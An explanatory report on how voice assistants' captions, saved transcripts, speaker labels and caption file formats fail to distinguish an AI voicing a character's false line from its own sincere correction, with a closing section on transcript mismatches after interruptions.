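# How captions, transcripts and speaker labels mark whose words an AI voice is speaking

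## How a voice conversation comes to have a written side

A voice assistant is a program that people talk to and that answers aloud. Current examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and the voice mode of Anthropic's Claude. Each uses a large language model, an AI model that produces a reply piece by piece from the conversation so far. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT every week through its voice and dictation features, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of its current voice models. Some want hands-free help with everyday things, while others practise a language or tell bedtime stories with it. Bedtime stories usually have characters, such as a wolf or a witch, so the assistant sometimes speaks a character's words rather than its own.

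A user writing a radio play might ask the assistant to voice a quack doctor. In character, the assistant says, "Antibiotics cure the flu." In the same turn, it then says in its own voice that the line is false, because flu is caused by a virus and antibiotics act against bacteria. The user will understand which words are the character's, but someone who walks in halfway through may hear only a calm voice recommending antibiotics for flu.

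In print, the two sentences are easy to tell apart. The first could be put in quotation marks or italics, or after the name QUACK and a colon, as in a script. When the sentences are spoken, listeners hear none of these, except perhaps the name. But most voice assistants now also show their words on a screen, where the marks could appear.

Product pages use the terms for this written side loosely, so this report defines them here. A live caption is text of the speech that appears on screen as the speech plays. A saved transcript is text of the conversation that stays in the chat history afterward. A speaker label, such as "You" or "Assistant", shows which party produced a turn. A role tag sits inside a turn and shows in what capacity the party is speaking at that point. It may be a character's name or a word like "quotation" or "narration". A spoken mark gives the same information in the audio,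 through an announcement, a change of voice or a tone.

In the radio play, both sentences have the same speaker label because the assistant produced both, so only a role tag or a spoken mark can separate them. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, picking another voice during a conversation starts a new call in the same chat, so the user cannot give the quack a second preset voice for one sentence and then switch back. The user can ask for a different tone or pace, and the assistant can act a little, but the quack and the assistant otherwise sound like the same person.

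### What the products put on the screen

At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT help page described three versions of voice. Live can listen and speak at the same time, and ChatGPT's replies appear as text in the chat while it speaks them. Advanced is the previous real-time version, which people still need for sharing video or their screen. Its users on iOS and Android can get captions of the replies by selecting a button marked "cc". Standard works turn by turn, and OpenAI mentions no captions for it.

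After a voice conversation ends, ChatGPT adds a transcript to the chat. OpenAI says voice transcripts "are not verbatim records" and may differ from what either party said, especially when the two talk over each other, there is background noise or the conversation moves fast. People who want exact text of their own words can use the separate dictation feature, which lets them correct the text before sending it.

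Showing a voice conversation as text in the chat window by default is fairly new. Until late 2025, a voice conversation in ChatGPT opened on a separate screen with an animated orb. Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat* reported in November 2025 that voice had moved into the ordinary chat, where users could watch a transcript as they talked, and that the old screen had become an option in the settings.

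According to Google's undated help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*, users turn on captions by starting a conversation and tapping a captions button at the top right. Captions then stay on for every later conversation until the user turns them off, and the user can change the size and style of the text. Ending the chat brings up a transcript.

Google does not specify there whose words the captions cover, but reporters did when the feature arrived in June 2025. Li, in *Gemini Live rolling out captions for quiet conversations*, described them as a way to read Gemini's responses in real time, in addition to the transcript that users already got at the end. PhoneArena's *Gemini Live just added a key feature for talking quietly* said more explicitly that the user's words do not appear in the captions, only in the transcript afterwards. So during the conversation a reader saw the quack's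 line and the correction, but not the request that explained them.

The captions were also small. 9to5Google, the news site that Li edits, reported that at launch they took up three lines and users could not move or resize them. Google's current settings for size and style may have eased that. But in a three-line window, a name shown only at the start of a long speech would soon scroll out of sight.

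According to the same reports, Gemini Live previously would not start a conversation when the volume was too low. Captions removed that limit, so someone without headphones in a quiet office could ask a question under their breath and read the answer. That person has only the text and misses any spoken mark, however well acted. It is just as common for a user to have only the sound, because the captions disappeared when the user left the full Live screen, and Gemini can keep talking in the background or while the phone is locked. That user misses any marks in the text until they open the transcript.

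Anthropic's *Use voice mode*, also undated, describes Claude's voice feature as a beta. On the web and in the desktop program, the user's spoken prompt fills the chat's input box as they talk. Text transcripts of the whole conversation go into the chat history, as they do for typed conversations. *Use voice mode* mentions no captions of Claude's speech while it plays. To prevent impersonation, Anthropic offers only a limited set of preset voices and designed Claude to produce original responses "rather than reproduce text exactly", so when Claude reads a text aloud, it may not follow it word for word.

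None of the three companies describes, on these pages, any mark for a role or a quotation within the assistant's words.

### Written first and then read out

There are broadly three ways to produce captions for a voice conversation. The results look much alike on a screen, but how the captions are produced determines whether they can include marks that the voice doesn't speak, and whether they are evidence of what the assistant said.

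The oldest design is the cascade, which chains three programs. Speech recognition software transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply to that text, and text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI now describes the result as slow and stilted, with information lost between models. The Standard option still transcribes the user's speech before generating an answer.

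Some of the lost information marks a role. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an account by two OpenAI engineers, point out that cascades ignored cues such as tone and pacing. If the playwright says the quack's line in a silly voice before asking for a better line, the language model in a cascade receives only the text "antibiotics cure the flu".

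In a cascade, the reply exists as text before there is any sound, so it can include names in capitals, colons, quotation marks and italics, and the application can display them all. Text-to-speech software doesn't pronounce quotation marks, though it may change its tone around them. It will probably read out a role tag such as "QUACK:", however, so a developer who wants the tag to be silent has to keep two versions of the reply, one for the screen and one for the voice. That is not difficult to build, but somebody has to make sure the two versions differ only in the marks.

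A newer design keeps the same order inside a single system. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (Tan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Thinker–Talker architecture and gives Qwen3-Omni as the example. The Thinker generates text, and the Talker generates speech from that text. For someone reading a caption, this is close to a cascade, because the speech follows a written reply, which can contain punctuation that has no sound.

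Text of this kind reliably shows what the model wrote. It does not change when the user interrupts, the connection drops or the speech software garbles a word, so it can contain sentences that nobody heard.

GPT-Live, the model family behind ChatGPT's Live option, uses some text that is written before the voice speaks but is not the text of the speech. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model passes the work to a text model in the background (GPT-5.5 at the July launch) and talks about the result when it comes back. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, warns that the voice model may paraphrase text an application gives it to say aloud. Developers should therefore build captions from the transcript of the spoken output and show updates from the background model separately.

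So if the background model wrote the quack's scene as a script, with names and quotation marks, the listener would hear the voice model's version of it. The caption would follow that version, and the names and quotation marks might never reach the screen. The interface also has a channel for context that the voice model is not supposed to say. OpenAI's *Fork WebSocket*, a reference page for the interface, describes it as silent context that can still influence later speech. An application could use it to tell the model that the next line belongs to a character, but that label would be for the model, not the reader.

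### Written alongside the sound

A speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, with or without accompanying text. Many produce text because, as Tan and colleagues explain, an explicit text stream guides the audio and gives some control over what the model says. They list Moshi, a speech and text model from 2024, among the systems that generate spoken responses, and they closely study two others, Step-Audio 2 and Baichuan-Audio.

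These two work with tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes. A text token is a word or part of one, and an acoustic token stands for a piece of sound. The model produces both kinds in one sequence, alternating between a few text tokens and some acoustic tokens. Software turns the acoustic tokens into audio, so the speech can start before the reply is complete. Each new text token depends on everything before it in the sequence, including the acoustic tokens.

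Text tokens include punctuation, so a model with this design can write a quotation mark that has no counterpart in the sound. Whether it would put quotation marks around the quack's line depends on the text it saw in training. Tan and colleagues did not examine this, since their tests concern right and wrong answers. A name written before the line seems more likely to be spoken here than in a cascade, because the text guides the speech directly and developers have no convenient point between the two at which to remove the name.

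Experiments by Tan and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about treating such text as proof of what the model said, even though the same run produced both the text and the speech.

One study tested models on the same spoken questions in two modes, text only and text with speech, and scored the written answers by the same rule. On 1,402 spoken mathematics questions, Step-Audio-2-mini got 75.32% right when it only wrote, but its internal text was right only 32.45% of the time when it also spoke. Baichuan-Audio-Instruct fell less, from 66.26% to 53.85%. The same model therefore writes different text when it also speaks. An application that generated a new text-only answer to get a clean transcript could print something quite unlike what the user heard.

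The other reason is a gap between the internal text and the sound. When the researchers transcribed the speech with a recogniser and scored the transcript, its accuracy was three to four points below that of the internal text for both models. After they retrained Step-Audio-2-mini to write better answers while speaking, accuracy rose to 58.92% for its internal text but only to 36.16% for its speech. Recogniser errors may explain part of this gap, since a misheard number counts as a wrong answer, but they probably don't explain all of it, because the same recogniser had produced a gap of under four points before the retraining. Text written alongside the sound is therefore better described as closely related to the speech than as a record of it.

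### Transcribed from the sound afterwards

The remaining way is to generate the speech first and then run speech recognition on it. Tan and colleagues did this for their scoring, with a widely used recogniser, Whisper. A developer can do the same with OpenAI's interface for GPT-Live, which lets an application store a conversation and download a stereo recording with the user's audio in the left channel and the assistant's in the right. Transcribing the right channel gives the assistant's words, so there is no need to guess from the voice who was speaking.

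A recogniser works only from sound. It adds commas and full stops, and it might put quotation marks around a sentence if the wording or tone suggested them, but it cannot restore a name that nobody pronounced. The quack's line would appear as a plain sentence, followed by a plain statement that it is false. The transcript would attribute the line to the quack only if the assistant had said so aloud, for example by starting with "The quack tells his patient".

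In exchange, the reader gets better evidence, because the text comes from the sound and so cannot include a sentence that the model wrote but never voiced. It can still get single words wrong ("flu" and "flew" sound the same), and it depends on which sound the recogniser received. According to OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference for the company's earlier voice interface, the server produces audio faster than the listener's device plays it. A transcript of all the server's audio can therefore run past the point where the user interrupted.

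Developer documentation mostly gives hints about which of these methods each company uses. OpenAI describes the text of the assistant's speech in the Realtime interface as a "model-generated transcription of audio output". For the newer interface, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes GPT-Live-1 as "natively" providing response text, and the reference page defines each fragment as text for the assistant's audio in a certain stretch of time. These descriptions tie the text to the sound and suggest that it comes from the voice model, but they don't specify whether the model writes the words just before it voices them, together with the sound, or just after. Google's interface is similarly ambiguous. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists transcription of the user's audio and of the model's audio response as two separate settings,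 but the word "transcription" alone doesn't establish how the second one works.

OpenAI's advice to developers suggests, more clearly than the names do, that the company doesn't take the model's own text as proof of what the model said aloud. For applications that must read out a legal notice, such as a warning that the call may be recorded, OpenAI recommends giving the model an instruction with the exact wording and then checking the audio itself to see whether the model said it. Where the wording has to be certain, the company advises playing a recording instead.

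### The user's half of the transcript

The user's half of a saved transcript usually has a different origin from the AI's half. In a cascade, the language model receives the recogniser's text, so if the recogniser makes a mistake, the model responds to that mistake, and the transcript shows both the mistake and the response. Claude's voice mode on the web appears to work this way, since the spoken words fill the input box before Claude responds, but Anthropic does not describe the underlying system.

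A speech-to-speech model works from the user's audio and does not need a transcript. To show the user's words on screen, an application needs another program to transcribe them, which in OpenAI's Realtime interface is a separate speech recogniser. As a result, OpenAI says in its reference, the transcript may diverge somewhat from the model's own interpretation, and developers should treat it "as a rough guide".

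This could matter a good deal for the radio play. If the user asks for a quack doctor and the recogniser writes "quick doctor", the assistant in a cascade would play a doctor in a hurry, and the user would notice at once. A speech-to-speech model may hear the word correctly and play the quack, while the transcript has a request for a quick doctor followed by the assistant's claim that antibiotics cure the flu. The transcript is then missing the word that would show the false claim was part of the performance.

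The recogniser also runs in parallel with the reply, so its text may arrive before or after the reply does. It can fail completely while the voice model still answers normally. The interface has a special message for this failure, which leaves the application showing the answer without the user's question.

The recogniser can also be replaced. In its list of server messages, OpenAI names several transcription models that a developer can choose for the user's speech, and some of them, such as gpt-4o-transcribe, are due to shut down in February 2027. A new recogniser could transcribe the same spoken request differently, even if the voice that answers it stays the same.

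OpenAI (2025) published a recipe in November of that year in which the application sends the voice model a second request after each user turn, asking it to transcribe what the user just said. The application keeps the transcript out of the conversation so that the model does not mistake it for part of the dialogue. Because the transcript comes from the same model that answered, it is a better guide to what the model took the user to be saying. But the model produces it in a separate run with different instructions, so it can still differ from what the model understood in the first run.

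GPT-Live-1 may have made the recipe less necessary. OpenAI said in its September 2026 announcement that the model natively provides transcripts of the user's speech along with its own response text. The warning on ChatGPT's help page still covers both the user's words and ChatGPT's.

### From a stream of words to messages

However the words are produced, someone still has to arrange them into chat messages. In older systems this happened automatically. A program called a turn detector detected when the user had finished speaking, the assistant replied, and each turn became a message. GPT-Live has no turn detector in the audio path. It listens and speaks continuously, murmurs "mhmm" while the user is talking, and lets the user talk over it.

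An outside developer receives two streams of text fragments, one for the user and one for the assistant. Each fragment has a start and an end time in milliseconds, but OpenAI cautions that these are approximate and do not mark exact word boundaries. A fragment may be only part of a sentence, and no signal marks the end of a turn, so the developer decides which fragments belong together. OpenAI suggests letting both parties' captions grow independently, so that an assistant's "Sure" in the middle of a caller's sentence appears separately without splitting the sentence. The developer must also match the text to the playback, because on one of the two kinds of connection the audio arrives without timestamps.

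In ChatGPT itself, according to Uberti and Malkani, OpenAI's server arranges the conversation into messages. As audio arrives, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is to talk, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message is provisional, so its text, its timing and even the party it is assigned to can change as more speech comes in. Once one party's turn has lasted long enough, the server makes the message final. A short "okay" from the assistant need not become a message, though a substantial interjection often should. The server also tries to keep the assistant's displayed replies coherent when the user speaks in the middle of them.

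The engineers describe a trade-off between speed and certainty. If the server commits too early, the history breaks into fragments and messages change order. If it waits too long, the text lags behind the voice. They therefore kept two versions: a speculative one for the app's conversation view, which can be corrected as the conversation continues, and an authoritative one for uses that need a final text, such as the logs that OpenAI analyses. A person reading along during the conversation sees the speculative version, in which both the text and the speaker labels may still change.

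All of this machinery looks only for the point where one party stops speaking and the other starts. The assistant speaks both the quack's line and its own correction in the same voice, with perhaps half a second between them. If the playwright laughs in that half second, the server may well treat the laugh as too slight to break up the reply, and both sentences about antibiotics end up in a single message under the assistant's name.

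## What speaker labels, role tags and italics can tell a reader

The message with both sentences about antibiotics is correctly labeled "Assistant", because the assistant spoke both. But a reader could easily take the label to mean that the assistant believes both. The label shows who produced the sound, but not who is supposed to be speaking or who endorses each claim. Here the supposed speaker changes halfway through from the quack to the assistant, and nobody in the conversation endorses the claim that antibiotics cure the flu.

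### The parts of a speaker

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) called it an "obvious but insufficiently appreciated" fact that the "words we speak are often not our own". The book's essay "Footing", first published in 1979, divides the speaker into parts. The animator makes the sound, the author chooses the words, and the principal is someone "whose position is established by the words that are spoken", meaning the person who answers for them. Goodwin's *Participation* (2004) lists a fourth part from the same essay, the figure, which is a character the animator depicts. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* finds that Goffman used "footing" for an almost bewildering range of things, but it treats this division of the speaker as the core idea.

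People often voice each other's words. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a conversation in which a woman called Ann tells a story and repeats something her husband Don said. Ann is the animator of Don's words, while Don is their author, and she holds him accountable for them in her story. As she repeats them, she also shows what she thinks of what he did. The assistant does both things too, but it speaks the quack's line first and then comments on it.

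The table applies these terms to the radio play and to a case of reading aloud.

| Words | Who produces the sound (animator) | Who is supposed to be speaking (figure) | Who chose the words (author) | Who stands behind the claim (principal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quack's line | the assistant | the quack | the assistant | nobody outside the play |
| The correction | the assistant | the assistant | the assistant | the assistant |
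| A pharmacy leaflet that the assistant reads aloud | the assistant | the leaflet's writer | the leaflet's writer | the pharmacy |

The label "Assistant" fills in only the column for the sound, and it is the same in every row. (Whether the assistant or the company that runs it is responsible for the correction is a legal question. For a reader, the main thing is that someone is putting the claim forward as true.)

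According to the EMCA Wiki, a reference work on the study of conversation, speakers are commonly the animator, author and principal of their words. Readers who see only a name will therefore usually, and reasonably, assume that the named speaker has all three roles. When the assistant is playing a part, that assumption leads them to identify the wrong principal.

*Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses in training its models, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, and the distinction is useful beyond Anthropic's own products. It defines a sincere assertion as "a genuine, first-person assertion of a claim being true". An assertion is performative if "both speakers know" that it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks Claude to play a role, or even to lie, and Claude does so, its false statements don't break its honesty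 rules. Nor do the arguments in a persuasive essay that a user has asked for.

The words "both speakers know" matter for transcripts because a transcript can reach someone who was not one of the speakers. The playwright asked for the quack's line and knows it is a performance. The playwright's daughter, who finds the transcript on the family tablet, may not know. She can work it out from the request if the transcript includes it and the speech recogniser got it right. Otherwise, a role tag may be the only sign that the line was part of a play.

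A character's name doesn't show whether a claim is sincere. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it a persona, and its example is "Aria from TechCorp". Aria is a figure in Goffman's sense, but a customer who asks Aria what a product costs will rely on the answer. Anthropic forbids these businesses from having Claude give false information that could deceive the user. In a persuasive essay, by contrast, Claude speaks performatively without playing a character. A name in a role tag shows who is supposed to be speaking, but readers need a further label, such as "fiction" or "argument on request", to know whether anyone is sincerely making the claim.

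### Names, chevrons, colours and positions

Captioners have had to show who is speaking since long before voice assistants existed. The *Captioning Key*, from the Described and Captioned Media Program (DCMP), dates the first captioning of films in America to 1951. DCMP lends captioned and described educational media to teachers and families in the United States, and many other captioners use its rules.

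DCMP prefers to place the caption under the person speaking. Where that isn't possible, the speaker's name goes in parentheses on its own line. Netflix's guide for American English subtitles puts the name in square brackets, preferably on the same line as the words, and only where the picture doesn't already show who is speaking.

When an actor plays someone else, DCMP tells captioners to identify the actor as the person in the role, for example "(as George Washington)". Unlike a bare name, the word "as" shows that somebody is playing Washington. A label such as "(as a quack doctor)" would suit a voice assistant well. It names the character, hints that someone else is voicing the character, and would discourage most readers from taking the medical advice.

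Chevrons on their own show only that the speaker has changed. James Madison University's *Transcription Guidelines*, adapted from DCMP's, put two chevrons (>>) before each new speaker and add a name for anyone off screen, as in ">> (Narrator): She went to the park." A captioner who goes by the sound wouldn't put any between the quack's line and the correction, because the same voice produces both. Netflix's hyphens, which separate two speakers within one subtitle, have the same weakness.

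Colour can also identify speakers. Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, lists it alongside punctuation and position, and asks for a label on the first subtitle where the source of the speech isn't immediately apparent. Clearcast's *Subtitling Style Guidance for TV Ads* tells subtitlers to keep each speaker's colour the same and to choose from a short list that includes white, yellow and cyan. Colours separate speakers without naming them, so the reader has to work out that yellow means the quack. Someone who opens a transcript in the middle has no key to the colours, and some readers can't see them at all.

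DCMP's *Captioning Tip Sheet* puts the caption for a person who is thinking or dreaming in italics above the person's head. This placement requires a picture of the speaker, which a voice assistant doesn't have. Many chat apps use position more simply, putting the user's messages on one side and the assistant's on the other. An app could also indent the quack's line or give it a separate bubble, though the reader would still need to know what the indent or bubble meant.

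Captions usually mark reading aloud with quotation marks. Netflix asks for them when a character is visibly reading aloud. DCMP asks for them when someone reads from a poem, book, play, journal or letter. Under its rule, each caption in the reading starts with an opening mark except the last, which has only the closing mark. This would help in a small caption window like the one Gemini Live had at launch, because the repeated opening mark shows that the reading is continuing.

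Under these guides, captions are generally meant to give the reader what a hearing viewer gets, and no more. DCMP tells captioners not to name a speaker before the soundtrack or on-screen text has done so, and Netflix has them write "[man]" or "[male voice]" until then. A role tag on an assistant's words breaks this principle when the voice gives no hint of the role, because readers then learn something that listeners don't. That seems a reason to add a spoken mark as well, rather than leave out the tag. Netflix's stated reason for its rule is to avoid giving away information that isn't yet in the story, which doesn't justify leaving listeners unsure whether a voice assistant means what it says.

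### Why italics are ambiguous

In Netflix's guide, italics mark narration and a visible character's unspoken thoughts. They also mark song lyrics, unfamiliar foreign words, titles of books and films, and words a speaker obviously emphasises, if punctuation can't convey the emphasis. Italics are also used for speech that comes through a device when the speaker isn't in the scene. Netflix's examples include telephones, GPS voices and AI assistants.

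If a Netflix film showed the playwright talking to a phone, both of the assistant's sentences would probably be in italics, because both come from an AI assistant. The italics would distinguish the assistant from the playwright, but they wouldn't show whether the assistant was speaking as the quack or as itself.

DCMP's list is similar. It includes off-screen dialogue, dreams, and new words where a programme defines them. But DCMP drops italics when only one person speaks throughout a programme, so a captioner who followed it for a recording of the assistant alone would put both sentences in ordinary type. Ofcom describes italics, punctuation and capitals as common ways to show emphasis or emotion.

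Italics can also confuse readers in a chat window because language models already use them for emphasis and titles. Suppose an app puts the quack's line in italics, and the assistant then explains that antibiotics do *not* work on viruses. The message now has two stretches of italics, but only the first marks a role. A reader can tell them apart because the first is a whole sentence and the second is a single word. If the quack's line were just "Antibiotics!", the reader would lose that clue.

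Professional captioners avoid the problem by using labels and italics together. In one of Netflix's examples, a storyteller's words follow the label "[narrator]", and Netflix keeps such labels upright even when the words after them are in italics. (DCMP puts the label in italics too.) The label identifies the speaker, and the italics help readers see where the narration starts and stops.

### What caption files can store

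A mark on the screen can be part of the text, or the software can generate it from information in the file. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has several caption file formats, and they differ in what they can record about a speaker.

WebVTT is the simplest format. W3C's *WebVTT* (2026) is a Candidate Recommendation Draft dated 20 May 2026, so W3C intends to make it a standard but still considers the text a work in progress. A WebVTT file is a list of cues, each with a time interval and some words. To show who is talking, the author puts a name in a voice tag, such as `<v Mary>`, before the words. The tag can also have classes, which are labels the author makes up, as in `<v.loud Mary>`. A style sheet can then show everything Mary says in one colour, or everything marked loud in a larger size.

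The quack's turn could look like this in WebVTT:

```
WEBVTT

STYLE
::cue(.performed) { color: yellow }

00:12.000 --> 00:14.000
<v.assistant.performed Quack doctor>[quack doctor] Antibiotics cure the flu.

00:14.500 --> 00:18.500
<v.assistant.sincere Assistant>[assistant] That's false. A virus causes flu. Antibiotics act on bacteria.
```

The word WEBVTT identifies the format. The next two lines are a style rule that turns anything with the class "performed" yellow. The timing below that makes the quack's line appear 12 seconds into the recording and stay for two seconds. The voice tag on the next line contains the class "assistant", which shows who produces the sound; the class "performed", which shows that nobody is asserting the claim; and the name "Quack doctor", which shows who is supposed to be speaking. The words in square brackets repeat the name in the visible text.

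The correction appears after a half-second pause. It still has the class "assistant" because the voice hasn't changed, but its other class is now "sincere", and the name in the tag is the assistant's own.

W3C defines a meaning only for the name. The three classes are made up for this example, and another company's software couldn't interpret them.

The square brackets repeat the name because browsers use the name in a voice tag only for styling and don't display it. W3C also allows for software that doesn't support style sheets, which must show the text and some standard colour classes but can ignore other styling. Such a program would drop the yellow from this style rule but keep the words in brackets. With the label, the quack's line has 40 characters, just under Netflix's limit of 42 per line, and two seconds is just long enough to read it at Netflix's top speed for adults of 20 characters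 a second.

The author also has to end each tag in the right place. Here the quack's line and the correction are in separate cues, and W3C lets the author omit the closing tag when a voice tag covers a whole cue. If both were in one cue, the author would have to add a closing tag after "flu", or the correction would be marked as the quack's speech.

WebVTT can also position captions. In one of W3C's examples, two speakers, Fred and Bill, each have a scrolling area that holds three lines. Fred's first caption is set to stay for 20 seconds but disappears after 12.5, when his fourth arrives. So it is safer to repeat a character's name in every caption of a speech than to give it only in the first.

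### Roles and actors in TTML2 and DAPT

The Timed Text Markup Language has a standard way to mark narration or quotation, which WebVTT lacks. Its second version, TTML2, is a W3C Recommendation, meaning a finished standard. A TTML2 file can list its speakers as "agents" and use the attribute `ttm:agent` to connect a piece of text to one of them. Another attribute, `ttm:role`, shows what kind of text it is. Its values include "narration", "thought" and "reproduction", and "reproduction" looks like the closest fit for a text that an assistant reads aloud.

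A fixed list of roles can be too coarse. Le Hégaret (2008), in *ttm:role only allows for one form of narration*, raised this about the first version of TTML and suggested a separate value for audio description, a spoken account of the picture for people who can't fully see it. A voice assistant would run into a similar problem. The value "narration" fits both a bedtime story and an account of how penicillin was discovered, so it doesn't show that the assistant is sincerely asserting only the account of penicillin.

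W3C's *Dubbing and Audio description Profiles of TTML2* (DAPT), a version of TTML2 for dubbing and audio description, is a Candidate Recommendation Draft dated 26 June 2026. It cannot become a standard until each of its new features has at least two independent implementations. One actor may dub several characters in a film, so DAPT gives each character a name and an optional "talent name" for the actor. The quack's entry could have "QUACK" as the name and "Assistant" as the talent name. This would put Goffman's figure and animator in separate fields, which neither a speaker label nor a WebVTT voice tag provides.

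DAPT also requires each script to declare its type. Two of the four types are "preRecording", for a script that actors have yet to perform, and "asRecorded". Text from a voice assistant could use the same declaration, and W3C mentions speech recognition output as a possible use of DAPT. A reply that a cascade writes before speaking it is like a "preRecording" script, while a transcript made from the sound is closer to an "asRecorded" one.

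Every part of a DAPT script must also have a mark for what it represents, such as `audio.dialogue`. None of the registered values is for quotation or fiction. Authors can add their own values if the added segment begins with "x-", so `audio.dialogue.x-quotation` would be valid, but other software might not recognize it.

None of the fields described here is a standard place to record who vouches for a claim. Film captioners can manage without one because the audience knows the actors are performing. But someone talking to a voice assistant may hear a performance and sincere medical information within ten seconds, in the same voice.

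### What chat software stores

Chat interfaces record less about the speaker than these formats can. In OpenAI's Realtime interface, each message has a "role" field, but it holds a speaker label, not a role tag. Its value is always "assistant" for messages from the assistant, so the quack's line and the correction would have the same label even if they were separate messages.

A developer can work around this by putting a tag in the text, as in the WebVTT example, or by keeping a separate list of which words belong to which character. But other software that receives the conversation would treat a tag like "[quack doctor]" as ordinary text, and would not receive the list.

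A search of public pages found no released assistant that tags characters within a spoken turn, though it could have missed an undocumented feature. A model may also, on its own, write "Quack doctor:" before a line, particularly when the user asks for a script. The tag then depends on the model's habits and the user's wording, and the application neither requires nor checks it.

### Who could supply the tag

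One candidate is diarisation software, which divides a recording by speaker, using voice or direction. A typical program cuts the recording into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers that describes the voice. It then groups pieces with similar numbers and treats each group as one speaker. The quack and the assistant share a preset voice, so the program will most likely put them in the same group. Direction doesn't help either, because both sentences come from the same loudspeaker or, in a stereo recording from OpenAI's interface, from the same channel.

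If the assistant gave the quack a high, wheezing voice, the numbers might differ enough to produce two groups. But a program that sensitive might also split the assistant's own speech whenever it whispered or got excited, and it might merge two characters who both wheezed. Even a perfect split would give only "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". The program couldn't tell from the voice that speaker 2 is a quack, or that nobody is sincerely asserting what he says.

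An application can label a voice more easily when the voice's task is set in advance. An app that reads a stored leaflet aloud has the text and can mark where the reading starts and ends. An app with a persona already has the persona's name. In an open conversation, though, the playwright can ask for a quack without warning.

A second language model could go through the transcript and mark the characters. It would judge by the words, so it wouldn't matter that the characters share a voice, but it would have only the transcript to work from. If speech recognition had turned "quack doctor" into "quick doctor", the second model might well treat the doctor's advice as real. It would also need a sentence or two of context, so its tags would come too late for a live caption.

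In most conversations, the model that speaks the line is the best candidate to label it, because it has the request and produces the quack's words in response. In a cascade, the application can keep the model's tag silent, but a speech-to-speech model may well say the tag aloud. Hearing "the quack says" would help listeners as well, but a playwright may not want it before every line.

A tag that the model generates can be wrong, like any other text it generates. The model can omit the tag, use the wrong character's name or let the tag run on too long. The people who write the model's instructions can also misuse tags. A company could have everything its persona says tagged as fiction, including health advice, and then point to the tag when a customer who relied on the advice complains.

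Missing tags do less harm than wrong ones. If the quack's tag is missing, the reader sees the label "Assistant" above both a false claim and its correction, as in today's products. A careful reader can still tell which words are the quack's. But if the model ends the tag one sentence late, the quack seems to claim that antibiotics cure the flu and then immediately contradict himself, and the assistant's warning looks like a line in the play.

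Developers could reduce this risk by automatically ending every tag at the end of a sentence or caption, so that the model has to open a new one if the character keeps talking. Most mistakes would then be missing tags. The text would be more cluttered, because a long speech by the quack would have his name in front of every sentence.

Ending a role tag automatically wouldn't help if the application sets one tag for the whole conversation. Suppose a storytelling app has Claude play a sea captain and puts the captain's name above everything it says. During a storm scene, a lonely user asks whether there is a real person there. Anthropic doesn't allow businesses to have Claude claim to be human when a user directly and sincerely asks, so Claude drops the role and answers that it is an AI. The app prints that answer under the captain's name, in the same italics as the storm scene.

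## Text that was never heard and speech that was never written down

The sea captain's app shows the right words under the wrong name, but sometimes the words are wrong too. A mismatch is any difference between the sound of a voice conversation and its caption or saved transcript. The text can include words that nobody heard, leave out words that somebody heard, misquote the user, or give one party's words to the other.

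Most reported cases come from the developer forums of OpenAI and Google, where people who build voice applications describe faults and ask for help. Each post is one user's account, and neither company confirmed a cause in the threads described here. People also tend to post when something breaks, so the threads are some evidence that a fault can happen but little evidence of how often it does. OpenAI's documentation is stronger evidence. It confirms that the company's system can't match the text to the sound exactly after an interruption, and that the transcript of the user's words can differ from what the model understood.

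### Cut off by an interruption

The server sends speech faster than the loudspeaker plays it, so the playwright's app may already have the audio and text of the whole turn, including the correction, when the quack says "Antibiotics". If the playwright starts talking right after "flu", the app stops the sound, and the correction remains only as text.

The guide OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* calls the removal of the unplayed part "truncating". On two kinds of connection, WebRTC (a standard for live audio in browsers) and SIP (a standard for internet phone calls), the server manages the store of outgoing audio. It therefore knows how much has played and cuts off the rest by itself. On a WebSocket, a simpler two-way data connection, the application plays the audio and has to take part in the cut:

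1. The server detects that the user has started speaking, notifies the application and cancels any response that is still in progress.
2. The application stops the playback and notes how much of the response has played.
3. The application sends a message called `conversation.item.truncate`. It identifies the response and gives the time played, in milliseconds, in a field called `audio_end_ms`.
4. The server removes the audio after that point from the conversation, along with the text for it.

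If the quack's line lasts two seconds, a value of 2000 would cut the turn right after "flu".

The server doesn't send back a shortened transcript. According to OpenAI, the model "doesn't have enough information to precisely align transcript and audio". The application still has the full text it received earlier and the time at which the sound stopped, but no indication of which word was playing then.

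The developer can leave the full text on the screen, delete it or estimate where to cut it. Suppose the app cuts the text in proportion to the time played. The quack drawls his line over four seconds, and after a half-second pause the assistant takes four seconds to say, "That's false. A virus causes flu. Antibiotics act on bacteria." If the playwright interrupts at the end of the quack's line, 4 of the 8.5 seconds have played, so the app keeps the first 47% of the text, which is "Antibiotics cure the flu. That's false. A". The transcript would then include a denial that nobody heard. GPT-Live's approximate fragment times should improve such estimates, though the cut can still fall in the middle of a fragment.

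The server's copy also matters, because the model continues the conversation from it. In the OpenAI forum thread *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer interrupted long answers in OpenAI's demonstration program. Even after truncation, the server's transcript contained a sentence or two that had not played, often 5 to 10 seconds' worth. The developer then told the model to give three facts and to continue if interrupted, and said "hello" just after the model said "First". The model went straight to the third fact, as though the user had heard the first two. Another user suggested asking the model to count to 50 and interrupting it at 5. When asked how far it had got, the model gave a number in the 20s or 30s.

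Several people in the thread describe the same fault and give tests that anyone can repeat, so their reports are more convincing than a single complaint. The counting test is the weaker one, because a model that has lost its place might guess. The thread also concerns an older model (one user names GPT-4o-realtime). The developer who started it said the problem shrank after a few weeks, though later posters still ran into it.

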